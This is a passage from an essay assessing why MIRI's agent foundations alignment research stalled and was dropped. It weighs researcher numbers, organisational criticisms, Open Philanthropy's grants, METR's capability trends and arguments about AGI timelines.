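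This account combines a claim about how soon AGI will arrive with a claim about how fast the research was progressing. If Soares was right that the research needed about a century at its old pace, it was already much too slow before language models improved, even for someone who expected AGI in fifty years.

Soares and Yudkowsky also think that, even with more time, people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhanced human minds first, for example by running copies of them on computers, and left alignment to the smarter people who result. In its announcements, MIRI emphasises that AI advanced faster than the research, but its two most senior researchers also seem to have decided that the problem was too hard for anyone now alive.

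MIRI was no more hopeful about other people's research. MIRI (2024) wrote at the end of that year that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the larger field. In an earlier statement, MIRI said that no research direction it knew of offered significant hope, though several offered a "tiny scrap of hope". So MIRI's withdrawal is not a reason to prefer interpretability, prosaic alignment or the newer mathematics to the original programme, because MIRI's pessimism applied to them too.

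Some people at MIRI still think well of the programme. Asked in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser how it could tell that a project had achieved its goals, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it produced a great deal of good research and many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency among people who work on AI. The employee was giving a personal opinion, and also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had yielded essentially nothing. The employee judged agent foundations by its influence, which is a reasonable measure of deconfusion but would not satisfy anyone who wanted an exact specification of a safe agent.

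### What four researchers could have found

Even if the programme had continued, its slow progress would be some evidence that the problem is very hard. In a 2021 discussion with Wentworth, Garrabrant tried to estimate how strong this evidence was. He thought the two programmes had such similar aims that Wentworth should treat MIRI's lack of progress as if people had worked on his own programme, without success, for at least half as long as MIRI had worked on its programme.

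Garrabrant did not consider this a large adjustment, because MIRI had averaged only about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, counting only those whose work was public enough for outsiders to notice a lack of progress. That comes to about 40 researcher-years, half of which is 20.

A made-up example shows why the number of researchers matters. Suppose Wentworth starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a theory of agency is within reach, and that if it is, every 20 researcher-years of work have a one in four chance of finding it. After 20 researcher-years without success, he should lower his estimate from 50% to about 43%. If MIRI had employed 40 people instead of four, there would have been 200 researcher-years without success, and his estimate should fall to about 5%. With so few people, the decade of work was a weak test of the idea.

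Garrabrant expected the problem to get much more attention in the following decade, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers. Another participant in these debates argues that hard problems are usually solved by geniuses, large groups or both, and that humanity has not yet made even a half-serious attempt at alignment. This is a good reason not to treat the programme as refuted, but a weaker reason for optimism, because a problem that nobody has properly attempted could still be insoluble.

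### How MIRI ran the research

MIRI's failure is even weaker evidence if it used its few researchers badly. Kosoy believes MIRI made important progress but missed an opportunity to do much more. She says it was poorly organised, was something of an echo chamber, gave too much weight to its founders' views, and was kept by hubris from engaging enough with earlier research. She mostly hadn't felt comfortable criticising MIRI while it was funding her work, though it never pressured her.

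She also accuses MIRI of "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers". She presumably means that it chose problems to suit its tools instead of looking for the tools its problems required. This resembles the streetlight criticism, but it comes from someone who thinks any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations.

Outside reviewers gave Kosoy's criticism some support. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had four technical advisers and eight academics assess them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor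 would have done substantially more, which one would expect if MIRI's researchers were able but too cut off from experts in the relevant fields.

The review was not a very good test, however. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, so the five results weren't a fair sample of MIRI's work. One was an unfinished paper by Kosoy, which received very mixed reviews. Another was logical induction, which the academics never saw because MIRI had not yet written it up.

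Demski describes a different problem in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He found that secret research gets less feedback than public research, and he thinks this slowed the work significantly, although some of his colleagues disagreed. People at MIRI also assumed that "something would happen" if they discovered something good enough, but he never learned what. The decision about the team's future then took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. He doesn't say how much of the agent foundations work was secret. The researchers in Garrabrant's estimate worked at least partly in public, so secrecy can't fully explain their slow progress.

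Wei Dai objected to what MIRI meant to do with its theory. In his 2026 essay, Ngo wrote that too much regard for prestige had misled Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, about AGI for eight years. Ngo mainly blamed him for making a very similar mistake immediately afterwards by giving most of the money to prestigious institutions. Dai replied that MIRI had, for a similar length of time, kept to its own plan to build a friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He considered this a very bad strategy and argued that more money from Open Philanthropy to MIRI in 2016 would have paid for the attempt.

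Dai relied on a plan MIRI stated in about 2013 and on a later conversation with Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017. Taylor said MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. By 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system for particular tasks, but Dai did not think this affected the objection.

Ngo's defence was that the plan would at least fail gracefully, since MIRI would never reach the dangerous stage without first solving agent foundations. Someone who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade doubted that building an AI had been their main plan. This person also recalled that Carl Shulman, another early participant, had predicted about 14 years before that a small, careful team would abandon any design it could not show to be safe. MIRI did stop when its secret research did not work out, which favours Ngo's defence.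 Dai may still be right that MIRI misjudged what a handful of people could do. That would be a good reason to distrust MIRI's plans for using a theory of agency, but not a reason to think that the theory doesn't exist.

### Whether funders starved it

Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, made agent foundations a small part of a field MIRI had founded. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, groups connected with universities almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. MIRI's share of the 2017 total was under 10%. Ngo thinks Karnofsky was matching grant sizes to recipients' prestige.

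Open Philanthropy's own pages confirm the figures for MIRI and OpenAI, and they also list later grants that Ngo leaves out.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Not stated |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | Three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Not stated |

Ngo describes the 2016 grant as in significant part compensation for the time MIRI had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy gave this as one reason but said it would not have justified the full amount. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and to encourage a variety of approaches. It admitted that its judgment of the research might be wrong.

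The best evidence that a lack of money held MIRI back is a grant that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016 but didn't make. It would have given MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. By Garrabrant's estimate, that would have at least doubled the number of people working publicly on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy decided against the grant because it thought the research had made limited progress and was less promising than other work it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

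Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to benefit from the OpenAI grant mainly through a partnership, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. If transformative AI arrived sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. OpenAI also had other large sources of income, and Open Philanthropy was reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's budget. The two grants therefore had different purposes, and their sizes don't show how much Open Philanthropy valued one kind of alignment research over another.

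Prestige did matter, though. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) lists a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction among the main reasons for that year's larger grant. Open Philanthropy noted that others in the field regarded this researcher as outstanding. It was still sceptical after weighing its own advisers' opinions together. Ngo can fairly say that the funder relied on the approval of a profession that mostly did not yet take the risk from AGI seriously. But a funder that cannot judge the mathematics itself has to trust somebody, and Open Philanthropy had found it hard to identify anyone clearly qualified.

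Ngo also points to personal connections. By March 2017, two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were researchers at OpenAI. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the OpenAI grant. These connections are a reason to be cautious about Open Philanthropy's judgment, but Christiano had tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI.

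Lack of money explains much less about what happened after 2017. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called that year's grant by far the largest contribution the institute had ever received. Soares had told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, with two years' expenses in reserve, would let him stop putting extra time into fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. From 2019 to 2023, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. It held no formal fundraiser in the five years after 2019, and it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve.

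MIRI could therefore have afforded a larger agent foundations team, but it chose to focus on the engineering-heavy programme and later on policy and communications. The early shortage of money may still have had lasting effects. Ngo argues that the distribution of grants influenced what newcomers thought alignment research was, and later money would not have undone that. Yudkowsky has called it "a huge, huge mistake" that nobody spent more on alignment while the subject was small and unproven, though Ngo isn't sure which years Yudkowsky had in mind.

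The researchers who left MIRI faced a more obvious shortage, of money. A little over a month after losing his job, Demski had no funding and had set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with much the same work, and he planned to. His priority was still MIRI's problem of tiling agents, which he took to include the question of when people can trust an AI system.

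### When a deadline should change the plan

Someone who accepts that nobody refuted the programme may still think it is too late to continue it. Wentworth considered this in 2021, when his median forecast for AGI was about 10 to 15 years out. He said timelines mostly didn't matter to his plan, and that he would change it greatly only if AGI were 18 to 24 months away.

He reasoned that people were so confused about agency that even partial progress would help more than anything else he could do. When time began to run out, he planned to stop and put together the best alignment method that current understanding allowed. He expected this to take less than a year, and he left the rest of the 18 to 24 months for bad planning and a few rounds of revision. He compared his situation to having to build the tallest possible tower by an unknown deadline, and argued that the builder should study metals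 and beams for as long as possible instead of practising on stone towers.

One reader thought this left out several steps. Other people would have to search the method for weaknesses, and engineers would have to fit it to a working AI system. The company that built the first AGI might also have to be told about the method, or persuaded that it works. These steps could easily take another year, so Wentworth might need to change course earlier than he planned.

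The rule also works only if researchers know roughly how much time is left. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR finds that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A METR study from early 2025 had found that it doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

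If the newer rate continued for another 18 months, the task length would double five times and reach about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. After 24 months it would be about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. Anyone who thinks an AI system that can complete projects of that size would be AGI, or could soon build it, should conclude that Wentworth's deadline has arrived.

At the older rate, however, the length would reach only about 290 hours after 24 months, or less than two months of full-time work. METR's tasks are also largely in software, where a model can often find out quickly whether it has succeeded, and a trend in such tasks doesn't give a date for AGI. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay made this objection to earlier METR graphs, comparing them to graphs of rising solar panel efficiency, which don't show that the panels will ever do anything except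 produce electricity. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because METR's researchers reported in November 2026 that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Even so, METR's measurements are compatible with expecting AGI in two years or in ten.

Wentworth's progress is also a concern. In 2024 he and Lorell estimated that they needed to work roughly three to four times faster. A reader thought they were assuming that about ten years remained, and complained that they did not seem to be making much progress even on that timeline. If Wentworth's deadline has arrived, he would have to build an alignment method from what he has now. His theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept, but nobody can yet use it to give a trained network a goal.

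### Why giving up may be premature

Manheim argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky was "at best premature" in concluding that agent foundations no longer had time to make a significant difference. People who say that alignment must be solved within a few years usually assume that governments will fail to slow AI down or control its use. Manheim thought this assumption was too uncertain to settle what everyone should work on. He added that a short deadline makes every approach less likely to succeed, so it isn't an objection to theory in particular.

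Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in five years with nobody able to control it, and a 20% chance that slower progress or regulation gives researchers 25 years. A theory that takes 15 years to develop is useless in the first case, so the deadline reduces its expected value by four-fifths. A mathematician who would achieve almost nothing in five years of other safety research should still work on the theory, but someone who could improve the monitoring of existing AI systems this year probably should not.

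Manheim's argument is therefore good advice for some people, but not a reason to move the whole field back to foundations. METR's later results make longer timelines less likely than they seemed in 2023, but his argument would fail completely only if such timelines became very unlikely. One reader supported him, arguing that mathematical research is cheap because it doesn't require large teams of programmers or expensive computers. Kosoy is similarly uncertain about timelines. She thinks people's poor understanding of AI and agency is a reason for pessimism, but also a reason not to be very confident about anything, and she calls MIRI's extreme pessimism overconfident.

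MIRI's new strategy seems to strengthen the case for the research MIRI dropped. MIRI now wants governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If they do, theorists will have the time that Soares and Yudkowsky thought they lacked. One reader of MIRI's newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not also fund work on the problems people would need to solve during it. Even if enhanced humans eventually took over the task, they would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

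Someone speaking for MIRI answered that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including projects that would be worthwhile only if there were a pause. Its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it themselves. The same person thought the world was better off with the research than without it. This confirms that MIRI had doubts besides the lack of time, since a long pause would solve that problem.

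Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the January 2024 announcement. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. She wanted it to do more technical work that would help regulators, such as research on safety standards, and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for that work. Her proposal would give theorists something useful to do before anyone had a complete theory of agency, but it would also commit them to questions that regulators need answered soon.

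AI might make up for some of the lost time. One person drafted an open letter asking MIRI to keep the team because its research should be ready for a time when AI systems could help with it. The drafter dropped the letter after talking to the team and deciding that the team would be better off raising its own money and choosing its own problems than staying with an organisation that had lost hope in its work. Demski was also interested in using current AI to speed up safety research.

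Manheim was less enthusiastic when a reader asked whether language models could soon accelerate this kind of theory. He agreed that sufficiently general systems could help, but he expected them to speed up development of more powerful AI at least as much, so he thought the net effect would be harmful and preferred a pause. The kind of help also matters, because METR's clearest measurements of progress are on tasks with checkable answers, while much of deconfusion consists of deciding what question to ask.
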